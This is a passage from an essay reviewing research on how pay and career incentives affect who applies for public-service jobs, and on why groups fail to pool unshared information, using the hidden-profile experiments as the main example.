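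This is the opposite of the result with the campaign letters, where pay had less effect on people who believed in the cause. One possible reason is that the matched students had little room to do more in 15 minutes, whereas most stylists sold almost nothing and even the motivated ones could sell far more. Generous stylists may also differ from others in ways unrelated to HIV, such as how well they get on with customers. The stars also worked better where more neighbouring salons had them, which suggests that stylists wanted recognition as well as fewer infections.

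### Who applies for the job

An employer may worry that better career prospects will attract people who care less about the work. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, tested this in Zambia, where a national campaign to recruit health workers for a new post stressed career opportunities in some districts but not in others.

As expected, the career offer attracted less prosocial applicants overall, but the trade-off between talent and concern for others appeared only among the less talented. The extra applicants whom the health service hired were more talented and just as prosocial. An earlier draft, Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee (2016), reports that health workers recruited with the career offer made 29 per cent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of underweight children fell by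 5 percentage points. The published version reports a 25 per cent fall in child malnutrition. *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*, another early draft, reports that two of these workers more than doubled the health staff in an average community, which makes such a large effect easier to believe.

The recruits worked harder because the career offer had selected different people, who did not care more about the community than the others did. In Khan's experiment, stressing the mission to existing staff raised household visits by 16 per cent. The settings differ too much to compare exactly, but selection can evidently have at least as large an effect as motivation. Researchers who simply compared committed organisations with others could easily attribute to shared goals what abler staff had achieved.

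Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, found a more serious trade-off in Uganda, where the development organisation BRAC was recruiting village health promoters. The study varied the monthly earnings that women associated with the job. One part surveyed 6,845 women about their perceptions of the job, and another tracked applications among 4,863 potential candidates. According to a BRAC University summary of the paper, higher earnings attracted 36 per cent more applicants and made the post more likely to be filled, but crowded out prosocial candidates by 13 percentage points. Deserranno found that the most socially motivated recruits stayed longer and performed better.

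The candidates who stayed away were no less generous than before, but they took the higher pay as a sign that the job did less for the community. Handy and Katz recommended low pay because it puts off people who don't care about the work. In Uganda, high pay instead put off people who did care. An employer might keep such candidates by raising pay and also showing them how much the job helps people, though Deserranno's results don't show whether that would work.

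The two experiments offered applicants different things, and a promising career may not suggest to them that a job is less useful. The value of extra applicants also depends on how well the employer can choose among them. In Zambia the health service hired the talented newcomers, so it mattered little that the average applicant was less prosocial. An employer who could not tell applicants apart would hire people closer to that average.

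### Groups that want the right answer

People who share the goal may also report more honestly. *Personalities and public sector performance* (2015) finds that doctors in Punjab, Pakistan, who score higher on public service motivation and on a standard personality test attend work more and falsify inspection reports less. This is a correlation, and these doctors may be more conscientious in general. Even when everyone in a group is honest and wants the right answer, the group can fail to combine what its members know.

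*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) began a long series of experiments on this failure. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives a simple version of the problem. Three people have to choose between candidates A and B. There are four points for A and three for B. Everyone knows all three points for B, but each person knows only two for A, one that the others also know and one that they don't. All three therefore arrive preferring B, although together they have the evidence that A is better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Groups chose the better candidate 83 per cent of the time when every member had all the information, but members who had to pool it themselves often failed to do so.

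Stasser and Titus proposed that discussion is a biased sample of what the members know. A fact that three people know has three chances of coming up, while a fact that only one person knows has one. Suppose that each member remembers each fact with probability 1/2, mentions everything he remembers, and gives every point equal weight. The group will then hear each shared fact with probability 7/8 and each private fact with probability 1/2. On average it will hear 2.6 points for B and 2.4 for A. If it chooses the candidate with more points and tosses a coin when they are equal, it will choose A, the better candidate, only 41 per cent of the time, less often than if it had tossed a coin without any discussion.

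Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list other causes that researchers have reported. Members may have more information than they can remember, and they tend to recall facts that favour the option their own evidence pointed to before the discussion. Neither requires anyone to gain by withholding a fact. This problem differs from that of the business partner who hides bad news to keep his colleague working, and giving people written notes would probably help more than paying them to disclose.

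In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod published a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies spanning 25 years, and concluded that groups make better decisions when they discuss more of their unshared information. In wider research on teams, members share more when they are co-operative, when the discussion has some structure, and when the task has an answer they can show to be right. A shared goal may help by making people co-operative, but the other two conditions depend on the meeting and the task. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* examined the third condition with a murder mystery. All the groups discussed the same case, but some believed they had enough evidence to solve it, while others believed they could only make a judgement. The researchers suspected that groups who expected a definite answer would overlook fewer unshared clues.

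Even when people share a goal, their results can depend on how well they know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale also gave every group the same goal of identifying a culprit. Groups of strangers were the most likely to succeed when everyone had the same clues. When the critical clues were divided among the members, groups that included people who already knew each other did better because they pooled their information, while strangers tended to add up their separate opinions. Officials who trust their supervisors may likewise pass on more of what they know, so caring more about the work may not fully explain why politically aligned procurement officers get better results.
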